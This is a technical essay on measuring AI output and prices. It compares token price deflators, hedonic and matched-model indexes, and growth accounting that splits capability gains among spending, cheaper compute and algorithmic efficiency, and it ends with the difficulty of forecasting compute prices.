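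This index falls 97% a year, so a dollar buys about 35 times as many tokens from a given tier each year. But models' answers to benchmark questions have been getting about 2.2 times longer each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives a 16-fold annual gain in answers per dollar, which is a 94% fall in price. Combined with 142.3% growth in spending, this gives 39-fold growth in inference output.

They treat training differently, multiplying the growth in physical compute by a nearly threefold annual gain in training efficiency. That gives growth of 788%, or 8.9-fold. Combining the two, they estimate that quality-adjusted AI production grew 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025.

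With spending divided evenly between inference and training, the combined figure for 2025 is the simple average of 38.5 and 8.9, which is 23.7-fold. This is a Laspeyres volume index, which values both years' output at the earlier year's prices and so gives a lot of weight to whatever has fallen in price fastest. A Fisher index, which BEA uses, would give about 18.5-fold, or growth of 1,750%. Growth is very large under either formula, but it is more than 500 percentage points lower with the Fisher index.

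The 142.3% figure is also an estimate. Korinek and McKelvey hold each chip's rental price constant at the lowest contract rate they could find. Their alternative method, based on worldwide chip sales, gives spending growth of 166% in 2025.

The deflator also doesn't match the spending, because it tracks what developers charge for tokens, while the spending is what compute costs. Deflating one by the other works only if profit margins are steady. If developers' revenue had dropped from 2 times their compute cost to 1.5 times, real inference output would have grown 29-fold instead of 39-fold. In a related objection, the economist Nils Lehr commented on Roodman and Bye's article that investors cover large losses at AI companies. Some of the fall in prices may therefore be a subsidy. A subsidised price is still the right one for working out what buyers got for their money, but it overstates how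 much the technology has improved.

Korinek and McKelvey caution that benchmarks may not track economic value, and that people often use overpowered models for simple tasks. Their estimate of "AI GDP", roughly the value of AI output minus the electricity and labour that went into it, shows how much the second point matters. It is $251 billion for 2025, but $31 trillion at 2023 prices, about the size of the entire US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the dollar level has no useful meaning, though the growth rate can describe how fast the capacity to produce benchmark-quality answers expanded.

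### List prices and a capability score

Zhu's index covers many more models, with 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. No single benchmark covers them all, so Zhu combines 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability scale:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a × (capability − d) + error.

Here s is a model's score as a proportion, d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Ten "anchor" benchmarks, which both older and newer models have taken, tie the scale together over time. The hedonic regression is then

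ln(price) = constant + b × capability + month effect + error.

The coefficient b is the premium that sellers charge for capability, and the month effect tracks the price at constant capability. The premium has been shrinking, so Zhu estimates the regression over a 13-month window, keeps only the price change for the last month, and moves the window forward a month at a time.

The quality-adjusted price fell 51 log points a year, compared with a fall of 7 using matched models. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average list price of the models on sale rose 7 log points a year. Their average capability rose 1.46 standard deviations over the same 18 months, equivalent to 58 log points of price a year in the regression. The quality-adjusted change is 7 − 58 = −51, so all of the decline came from better models selling at similar prices.

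The decline was concentrated in a few months when important models came out, with February and September 2025 accounting for half of it. GPT-5 nano contributed 43% of the September drop, while models already on sale contributed essentially nothing. The index fell 81 log points between January and December 2025, then rose 5 by July 2026, with a 95% interval from a fall of 19 to a rise of 28. The annual rate of 51 log points therefore averages a steep fall in 2025 and no clear change since. The pause coincides with the rise in memory and server prices, but Zhu doesn't test whether the two are connected.

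The September 2026 version of the paper gave a faster decline, 73 log points a year, because it included August 2026. Zhu took that month's prices from live web pages and every earlier month's from archived ones. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Zhu concluded that the index's August drop came from the switch to live pages, and now ends the main series in July.

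### Six suspect benchmarks

If a benchmark's questions leak into training data, models can score well without being more capable. Zhu looked for this by checking whether each anchor benchmark behaves differently for models released in different years, after accounting for their overall capability. Six of the nine anchors that could be checked behaved differently, which is consistent with leaked questions, although models from different years differ in other ways too. Comparing models released before and after a benchmark's publication would be a more direct test, but this was impossible for seven of the ten anchors, which are older than nearly every model in the data.

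Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six flagged anchors. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the price index did. The size of the change depends on how the regression handles uncertainty in the capability scores, for which Zhu tried three approaches:

| Treatment of uncertain scores | Annual fall with all ten anchors, in log points | Without the flagged six | Difference |
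| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random draws from the plausible range (Zhu's main choice) | 51 (11 to 89) | 34 (−17 to 79) | 17 (−32 to 67) |
| Scores pulled toward the average of models that entered in the same month | 75 (43 to 107) | 35 (0 to 71) | 40 (23 to 59) |
| Scores used as if exact | 89 (59 to 119) | 38 (4 to 72) | 51 (30 to 74) |

The brackets hold 95% intervals, in which a negative number in the middle two columns is a price rise.

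With scores used as if exact, dropping the six anchors halved the premium for capability, from 100 log points per standard deviation to 48. The index multiplies the average capability gain by this premium, so it roughly halved as well. The gain itself was 1.48 standard deviations with all ten anchors and 1.55 without the six, so the index didn't slow because leaked questions had exaggerated how much models improved. A hedonic index depends on how far apart models are on the capability scale, and two scales that rank models in the same order can still place them at different distances.

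Zhu's main choice gives the lowest rate partly because the random draws ignore prices, which weakens the measured link between capability and price to about 61% of its true strength. If all ten anchors are sound, 51 is therefore probably too low, and a rate nearer 75 is more likely. If the six are contaminated, all three approaches give 34 to 38. The choice of benchmarks thus matters more than the statistical treatment, and public data can't settle which benchmarks to use.

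### What 142% growth in spending bought

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimated a much faster hedonic price decline of 71% a year, or 124 log points, between February 2024 and October 2026. Their regression covers models sold through OpenRouter and holds constant capability, speed and the amount of text a model can handle at once. It also accounts for whether a model is a reasoning model and whether its weights are publicly available. Each model counts in proportion to the tokens customers bought from it.

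Their matched-model index fell 14% a year with every model weighted equally. Weighted by tokens, it rose about 11% a year, because the developers of two popular models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, ended low introductory prices. The average price customers paid per token fell 17% a year. Customers thus took most of the gain as better models rather than cheaper tokens.

Zhu also reports earlier estimates. A quality-adjusted OECD index, which covers image and audio models as well as text models, fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 88 log points a year. Among threshold studies, Appenzeller (2024) found that prices fell tenfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that they fell five- to tenfold a year.

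| Estimate | Period | Log points a year | Percentage a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues, matched models weighted by tokens | Feb 2024 to Oct 2026 | +10 | +11% |
| Zhu, matched models | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | −7 | −7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, matched models, unweighted | Feb 2024 to Oct 2026 | −15 | −14% |
| Zhu, hedonic | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | −51 (−34 to −89) | −40% (−29% to −59%) |
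| OECD, quality-adjusted | Mar 2023 to Jan 2025 | −88 | −58% |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | Feb 2024 to Oct 2026 | −124 | −71% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, threshold | Published 2025 | −161 to −230 | −80% to −90% |
| Appenzeller, threshold | Published 2024 | −230 | −90% |
| Roodman, threshold, cost per question | Since 2023 | −256 | −92% |
| Korinek and McKelvey, tiers, adjusted for length | Applied to 2024 and 2025 | −277 | −94% |
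| Epoch AI, GPT-4's score on GPQA | Mar 2023 to Dec 2024 | −369 | −97.5% |
| Epoch AI, all thresholds | Late 2021 to early 2025 | −220 to −680 | −89% to −99.9% |

The range in Zhu's hedonic row covers the six combinations of anchors and treatments, not a confidence interval.

The next table applies some of these deflators to the 142.3% growth in US compute spending in 2025. It also divides each result by the 3.14-fold growth in physical compute to show how much more output each unit of compute would have produced.

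| Deflator | Real growth in output | Output per unit of compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu, matched models | 2.6× | 0.83× |
| Zhu, lowest hedonic rate | 3.4× | 1.08× |
| Zhu, main hedonic rate | 4.0× | 1.28× |
| OECD | 5.8× | 1.9× |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | 8.4× | 2.7× |
| Roodman | 31× | 10× |
| Korinek and McKelvey | 39× | 12× |

Depending on the deflator, the same spending implies real growth of anywhere from 2.6-fold to 39-fold. This range is more useful as a test of sensitivity to the deflator than as a set of alternative estimates for 2025. About half of the spending probably went to research and training, which API prices don't measure, and several of the deflators cover other years.

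The matched-model result is hard to believe because, as the last column shows, it implies that each unit of compute produced 17% less than a year earlier, at a time when developers were finding more efficient ways to build and run models. A large rise in developers' profit margins could reconcile the figures, because revenue would then have grown faster than spending on compute. Without such a rise, the matched-model index misses most of the improvement. The last column can't rule out the high estimates, because the physical data don't limit how much more efficient software can become.

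### Why the estimates differ

The choice of method affects the measured decline even within a single data set. Moving from matched models to a hedonic index adds 44 log points a year to the decline in Zhu's data, and about 109 in the data of Zhang and colleagues. Moving from a hedonic index to a capability threshold makes less difference. In Zhu's data, the lowest price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell 46 log points a year, and the lowest price among those above the 75th percentile fell 84. Both declines are within Zhu's hedonic range, so tracking the cheapest model above a threshold doesn't by itself produce declines of 250 log points or more.

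Timing explains part of the rest. Epoch AI's prices end in early 2025, while more than a third of Zhu's period falls in 2026, when the index was flat. Threshold studies that concentrate on recently reached scores also find faster declines, because the price of reaching a score falls fastest soon after it is first reached. In Roodman's data, the price falls 277 log points a year faster for a new score than for a two-year-old one, a difference as large as the entire annual decline in Korinek and McKelvey's deflator.

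Timing does not explain the gap between the two hedonic studies, though. In a single regression covering February 2024 to July 2026, Zhu estimated a decline of only 26 log points a year, with an interval that included a rise. Zhang and colleagues estimated a decline of 124 log points a year over almost the same months.

The gap between 51 and 277 more likely comes from which models are included and how they are weighted. Zhu gives every listing equal weight, including models that hardly anyone uses. For 56 models, Zhu also had data on OpenRouter usage in 2025. The hedonic index for those models fell 194 log points a year unweighted and 307 when weighted by tokens. The weighted figure is a 95% annual fall, about as fast as the fall in the deflator that Korinek and McKelvey built from the same marketplace. The sample is small and the interval runs from 170 to 406, but the result suggests that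 selection and weighting explain much of the gap.

Neither set of weights represents the whole market. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenRouter's customers are mainly software developers who can change models by editing one line of code, and they respond more to price and capability than other buyers do. The OpenRouter data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use an AI company's own chatbot. A company that tests a new model for months before adopting it benefits from a price fall later than an OpenRouter customer. For the US market as a whole, the token-weighted OpenRouter figures probably overstate how fast prices fall, and Zhu's unweighted figures probably understate it.

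All of these indexes also rely on list prices, which leave out discounts for large customers, for repeated text and for work that can wait. If those discounts have grown, buyers' costs fell faster than the indexes show.

### From tokens to finished tasks

The cost of completing a task is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses. Token use varies so much that list prices can be a poor guide to the total cost. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total cost was 38% higher, which implies that it used roughly seven times as many tokens.

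Such gaps between models can distort a price index only if they change over time, and token use has been changing quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. The cost fell about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. In log points, token use fell by 215, the price per token rose by about 105, and the cost of the result fell by 110. An index of the price per token would have shown a large increase even though the cost of reaching that score fell by about two-thirds.

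This example also casts doubt on part of Korinek and McKelvey's deflator. They reduce their estimate of the price decline by 79 log points a year because benchmark answers have been getting longer. But that trend covers models of rising capability, many of which score higher by writing more. If the tokens needed for a fixed score have been falling, as they did on FrontierMath, the adjustment goes in the wrong direction and the true price fell by more than 94% a year. One benchmark isn't enough to show that they have been falling in general.

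Zhu tried to measure the quality-adjusted price per completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. Depending on the version of the index, the estimated price rose 31 log points a year from April 2025, rose 79 from September 2025, or fell 48 from March 2026. The uncertainty interval for each estimate includes zero. The main weakness is the token counts, which Artificial Analysis collected only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months, so the index can't capture changes in how many tokens a model uses over time.

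Zhu's result is compatible with Roodman's 13-fold annual fall because the two studies follow largely different models. Zhu's per-task series include only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score in Roodman's data. Roodman's estimate is better evidence on the cost of reaching a benchmark score. It is less informative about the cost of typical work, where a customer may keep using an expensive model, run a task several times, or pay someone to check the result. A company can better approximate its own deflator by rerunning a fixed set of its tasks every few months with whichever model it would then choose, and recording the total cost.

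## Whether capability growth can be separated from spending growth

A capability deflator adjusts a customer's bill, but it doesn't show how much of a model's improvement came from better methods and how much from a larger training budget. Growth accounting, which economists use to divide a country's growth among labour, capital and technology, is the best tool for separating the two.

### Three terms in log points

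The calculation uses effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. A developer whose methods need a third as much computation as last year's has three times the effective compute on the same chips. Since training compute is spending divided by price,

effective compute = (spending / price of compute) × algorithmic efficiency.

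In log points, growth in effective compute is therefore growth in spending, minus growth in the price of compute, plus growth in algorithmic efficiency. The table uses current trends for frontier training runs and two estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency.

| | Growth per year | Log points | Share if algorithms gain 3× | Share if algorithms gain 10× |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher spending | 3.5× | 125 | 46% | 32% |
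| Cheaper compute | 1.43× per dollar | 36 | 13% | 9% |
| Better algorithms and data | 3× or 10× | 110 or 230 | 41% | 59% |
| Effective compute | 15× or 50× | 271 or 391 | 100% | 100% |

With a threefold algorithmic gain, a developer that froze its training budget would still have 4.3 times as much effective compute a year later (1.43 × 3). This is the simplest argument that capability growth can be separated from spending growth.

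Nobody observes the algorithmic term directly. Analysts estimate how much capability rose, subtract what extra compute should have contributed, and call the remainder algorithmic progress. The remainder therefore includes any error in the other terms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare it to the Solow residual, the part of a country's growth that its measured inputs don't explain.

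### How fast algorithms improve

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) tracked the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. According to the paper, this approach misses new capabilities. The computation that older methods would have needed to reach them may be astronomically large, and no one ever records it.

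The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of systems from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold a year. After an update to the data, the 95% interval for the annual gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The estimate also depends on the assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption is false and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

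*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that agree closely, with halving times of six to eight months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the three measure different things. One is the estimate for pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Another is an informal guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), covers the cost of running models. That paper divided the fall in the price of openly available models by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining threefold annual gain to algorithms.

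Estimates of catching up are much higher. They measure the yearly fall in the training compute needed to match a recently reached benchmark score. Epoch AI lists a median of 16-fold a year from a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher, and 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold from three methods that Anson Ho and colleagues applied in 2025. Ho, who compiled the list, gives a personal best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. That guess covers all training, including the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

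| Estimate | Design | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Compute to match one image classifier | 1.7× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical model of text prediction | 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | Statistical model of benchmark scores | 6× |
| Ho and colleagues, direct method | Compute to match earlier scores | 10× |
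| Scher | Compute to match earlier scores | 16× |
| Ho, best guess | Personal judgement based on all the evidence | 10× |

Catch-up rates can be absurdly high when the first model to reach a score used compute wastefully. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded monthly for a year, that fivefold reduction would be 244 million-fold. Later developers can also save compute by training a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute, but only because BERT already existed.

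The catch-up rate is right for predicting when cheaper models will match today's, but too high for explaining progress at the frontier, because a developer there has no better model to distil from. The threefold figure is too low for that purpose, because it leaves out the later stages of training, which have produced much of the recent improvement.

### From effective compute to a capability score

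So far the split applies to effective compute and not to capability. Getting from one to the other takes a function. The usual choice is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

score = constant + k × ln(effective compute).

The score is often the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate k at about 6.5 ECI points for each natural-log unit (100 log points) of compute. With the threefold algorithmic gain, the score should rise 17.6 points a year. Spending accounts for 8.1 of those points, cheaper compute for 2.3 and algorithms for 7.1.

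The actual rise has been slower. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, although a fivefold annual rise in compute should have added 10.5 even with no algorithmic progress. Either k is too high, or the compute behind the top-scoring models grew more slowly than the general trend.

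Families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size provide a check on k. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so a model with ten times as many parameters took about ten times as much compute. In Epoch AI's data, the 70-billion-parameter version scores 15.2 points higher than the 7-billion one, which makes k about 6.6. For Llama 3.1, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters adds only 13.6 points, so k is about 3.5.

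If compute grew fivefold a year and the score rose 14 points, a k of 6.5 implies an algorithmic gain of 1.7-fold a year, while a k of 3.5 implies 11-fold. Changing this one coefficient therefore covers most of the range in the published estimates. The Llama 3.1 value of k is very uncertain, because the 90% interval for the smallest model's score would allow a k from about 2 to 6.

Percentage changes in the ECI also aren't meaningful, because its scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, a gap of 15%. If it had chosen 30 and 50, the same gap would be 67%. Epoch AI describes the absolute values as meaningless and recommends comparing differences between models.

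The meaning of "twice as capable" depends on the unit that ECI points are converted into. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. On that scale, 14 points is a sevenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, which suits their algebra. Under that definition, the same 14 points is a 1.2-million-fold gain.

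The accounting can still be valid despite this objection because algorithmic efficiency is a ratio of two amounts of compute. To measure it, an analyst only has to judge when two models are equally capable, so relabelling the capability scale doesn't change the ratio as long as the models stay in the same order. It therefore makes sense to attribute 46% of the log growth in effective compute to spending, but much less sense to attribute 46% of the growth in intelligence to it.

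Even the ranking of models depends on the task, though. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index by 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. A developer could therefore have made large algorithmic gains in mathematics and small ones in programming, and no single rate would describe both.

### When spending changes the price of chips

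The three terms would be independent only if buyers' spending didn't affect the price of compute, which is true of a small company but not of the whole industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If chipmakers couldn't raise output and every buyer spent 3.5 times as much, prices would rise 3.5-fold and nobody would get more compute.

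The supply of AI chips is growing, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand as outstripping it in November 2026. When demand exceeds supply, part of each extra dollar goes to scarcity premiums and sellers' margins. Without the spending boom, the price of compute might have fallen faster than 30% a year.

Learning by doing has the opposite effect. Manufacturers find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it, so higher spending now can lower prices later. Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of computing power fell 15% each time cumulative output doubled. With output growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has since 2024, costs would eventually fall about 19% a year from this effect alone. Growth in spending would then have caused more than half of the recent fall in price.

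The price term is small enough to limit the error that learning by doing could introduce. If higher spending had caused the entire fall in price, spending's share of growth in effective compute would rise from 46% to 59%, and the algorithmic share would still be 41%. No similar limit applies to the effect of scarcity, because nobody knows how far chip prices would have fallen without it.

These effects don't make the accounting wrong about the past, because developers did pay those prices. But the split is unreliable for predicting what would happen if spending stopped growing, because the price trend would probably change too.

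### Paying for better algorithms

Developers also buy algorithmic progress. The 3.5-fold growth in the table covers only final training runs, while the algorithmic term includes the results of spending on researchers, experiments and training data. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on training data, and suspects that better data explains more of the measured progress than better algorithms do.

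To measure what developers get for this money, Cunningham and colleagues deflate research spending in the same way as any other nominal figure:

growth in research effort = growth in research spending − growth in the prices of research inputs.

The return to research is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. No existing price index suits this calculation, because research spending covers both compute, which gets cheaper, and salaries, which don't. Suppose research spending grows 3.5-fold a year, with a third going to salaries that rise 10% a year and the rest to compute that gets 30% cheaper each year. Research effort then grows 146 log points a year, and a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency implies a return of 0.75. The estimate would be 0.88 with no price adjustment, and 0.68 if salaries were also adjusted by the price of compute.

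Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation does not use prices. They assume that research staff, experimental compute and algorithmic efficiency all triple each year, so the return to research effort is 1. On this reading, research effort accounts for all of the growth in algorithmic efficiency, and the residual that looked like free progress came from a separate research budget.

Freezing that budget would slow progress a great deal. In the simplest version of their model with a return of 1, a constant research effort adds the same amount to algorithmic efficiency every year. Starting from 1, efficiency would reach 2.1, 3.2 and 4.3 over three years, instead of 3, 9 and 27. The calculation that gave 4.3-fold annual growth on a frozen training budget therefore holds only if research spending keeps growing.

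Research also needs compute that a developer can't easily replace with more staff. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A company that cut its compute budget and relied on better algorithms instead might stop finding such improvements.

The best argument for separating capability growth from spending growth is that growth accounting can be useful without identifying ultimate causes. Countries also pay for technological progress through research, and economists still find it useful to separate that progress from investment in machines. Unlike a chip, an idea can be used in every later training run once a developer has paid for it, and competitors who learn of it pay little or nothing. Much of the industry's algorithmic progress is therefore separate from any single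 company's own spending, although *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that frontier developers may keep more of their methods secret.

Capability growth also increases spending, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more compute. Better models also help with research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress could accelerate without any growth in outside inputs if each extra ECI point raised research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a 9% increase for each of the 16 points gained since early 2025. That self-reported figure is probably too high, though the effect per point also seems to be growing. Either way, part of this year's algorithmic term comes from last year's training runs.

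### Gains that depend on scale

The formula for effective compute treats a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier, the same whether a developer has one chip or 100,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the innovations they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient. Adding outside estimates for innovations they couldn't test brought the gain to about 76-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the standard estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

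They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. By Ho's reading of the results, it was 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The total gain from all innovations, extrapolated to 2023 budgets, was 3,360-fold. The move to the Transformer and a better division of compute between model size and training data accounted for 88% of that gain in log terms.

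If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of a basic Transformer.

In their calculation, compute grows 4.1-fold a year, so each log point of compute brings about 0.35 log points of apparent algorithmic progress. If that relationship still held, the split would change considerably:

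| | Usual split, log points | Counting scale-dependent gains as compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher spending | 125 (46%) | 169 (62%) |
| Cheaper compute | 36 (13%) | 48 (18%) |
| Better algorithms and data | 110 (41%) | 54 (20%) |

This illustrates how far the shares could move, but it is not a better estimate. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, so the result for 2023 depends on extending the trend by around five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that tuning the LSTM better might narrow the gap.

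Other evidence points to less scale dependence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested for it in historical data and found very little. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) checked whether compute had become more valuable for models released since late 2022. The estimates for later periods were all higher, but none was statistically significant. These results can be reconciled with the evidence for greater scale dependence, because the switch to the Transformer was long over by late 2022. Scale dependence may explain much of the progress of the 2010s but little of the progress since.

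Recent models support that view. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, but scores 150 on the ECI, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5. An algorithm that only works better with more compute can't explain that gain. Better data and more training in reasoning probably can, along with the extra computation that reasoning models use when they answer.

An analyst can still separate the contributions of algorithms and compute by stating the reference algorithm and the scale. Choosing the scale is like choosing between a Laspeyres and a Paasche index, because a new algorithm may be worth an 8-fold gain at the old scale and a 350-fold gain at the new one. The difference between those gains comes from the algorithm and the compute together, and no formula can attribute it to one or the other.

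Predictions also depend on why researchers found algorithms that favour large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for such algorithms because they expected compute to keep growing. If budgets stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that work better at the existing scale. If no such methods exist, a freeze in compute would also end most algorithmic progress.

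### Holding the budget fixed

Instead of splitting growth after the fact, researchers can fix a budget and track the best result that anyone achieves with it.

The clearest separation comes from a competition to train a small language model, NanoGPT, to a set standard as fast as possible. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates from the competition's records that algorithms improve about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. Growth in spending on training runs can't produce this result. But the estimate leaves out gains from better data and from methods that help only large models.

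In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead held pre-training compute fixed. Using about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026, they estimated the highest score a developer could expect on each of six benchmarks at each level of compute. They fitted these limits to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of the benchmarks, the share of newer models that scored at or below the limit was within two percentage points of the expected share, but the limit in mathematics kept rising. A fixed amount of pre-training compute therefore yielded about the same best score as before on those four benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold annual gain in efficiency.

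Comparing individual models gives a very different impression. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scores 137 on the ECI. Two Llama 2 models from July 2023 scored 106 with roughly half that compute and 114 with nearly three times as much. The best score at this compute budget therefore rose by roughly 11 to 15 points a year, about as fast as at the frontier, where budgets were growing severalfold.

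This comparison doesn't hold all spending fixed, however. If gpt-oss-20b learned from the output of larger models, their training cost belongs in its budget too. It is also a reasoning model and does far more computation per question than Llama 2. Epoch AI stresses that this cost recurs with every use, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers:

full cost per task = development cost / number of tasks + cost of running the model.

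A developer can improve the score at a fixed training budget by letting the last term grow. Conversely, the best score at a fixed price per task can improve because developers put more money into training and spread it over more users. Fixing one budget leaves the others free to change:

| Budget held fixed | What can still raise the score |
| --- | --- |
| Customer's cost per task | Cheaper chips, better algorithms and data, lower margins, larger training budgets |
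| Dollars spent on the final training run | Cheaper chips, better algorithms and data, distillation, more research, more computation per answer |
| FLOP in the final training run | Better algorithms and data, distillation, more research, more computation per answer |
| Data, model size and target, as in the NanoGPT competition | Better training methods, and more effort spent finding them |

Korinek and McKelvey's deflator and the other threshold prices belong in the first row. They measure customers' gains well, but growth in developers' spending can account for any share of those gains.

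Developers could produce a cleaner measure by retraining an old model with current methods, using the same number of FLOP as the original and no help from larger models. They would then test both versions with the same amount of computation per answer. Repeating this at several budgets would also show how much the gain depends on scale. The comparison would still leave out the cost of the research that produced the new methods. To include it, developers would have to publish their total research spending and a price index for what they spent it on. Cunningham and colleagues have asked them to release both.

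## Forecasting the price of compute before the money is spent

The price indexes described so far use prices buyers have already paid. A company drawing up a budget needs a deflator based on the price it expects to pay (an ex ante deflator), and that forecast can be wrong by a factor of two within two years.

### Why buyers can't know the price in advance

Buyers commit money long before they know how much computing it will buy. Alphabet has $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's compute between November 2026 and May 2033, however much it uses. If the contract's prices follow the market and Anthropic spends the money evenly over that period, a 10% annual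 fall in the price of compute would let it buy 1.4 times as much as it could at 2026 prices. A 31% annual fall, the rate for AI chips from 2023 to 2025, would let it buy 4.2 times as much. If the contract instead fixes the hourly price, Anthropic knows how much compute it will get but could be paying several times the market rate by 2033.

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. In the two years to the end of 2025, the H100 and H200 almost disappeared from new purchases. A company that approved a site at the start of that period would have filled it with chips that weren't yet on sale. Because chips improve one generation at a time, a forecaster has to predict when the next generation will ship, what it will cost and how quickly buyers will switch to it.

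Delays add to the problem. Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter to September 2026 was $45.2 billion, less than analysts had predicted, and Herrera reports that late deliveries of outside capacity were part of the reason. When spending slips into the next year, the buyer also pays that year's prices.

Shortages can reverse the direction of prices. A forecast that extrapolated the memory prices of 2023, for example, would have predicted a fall when prices later rose. In *The AI Bullwhip* (Tunguz, 2026), a venture capitalist describes how this happened. In 2023 buyers put off purchases of ordinary servers to pay for GPUs, and server shipments fell 22%. Memory makers, already losing money, cut production by as much as 40%. They then moved factory capacity to the fast memory that AI chips need, which takes about three times as much capacity per gigabyte as standard memory. Contract prices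 for business solid-state drives later rose 80% in a single quarter.

Tunguz expects new memory factories and production lines for turbines and transformers to open in 2027 and 2028. If demand is lower than expected by then, suppliers will have too much capacity and prices could fall sharply.

### A forecast from mid-2024

In the second quarter of 2024, chips averaged about 0.98 on Epoch AI's scale of performance per dollar, and the average had been growing 6% a year. A forecaster who extended that growth for 18 months would have predicted 1.06 for the last quarter of 2025. The actual figure was 2.32, which is 2.18 times the forecast (an error of 78 log points).

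Even a perfect forecast of spending would not have helped much in predicting how much computing power buyers would get. Spending in constant dollars rose 2.23-fold between the two quarters, so a forecaster would have expected buyers to get 2.4 times as much computing power, but they got 5.3 times as much.

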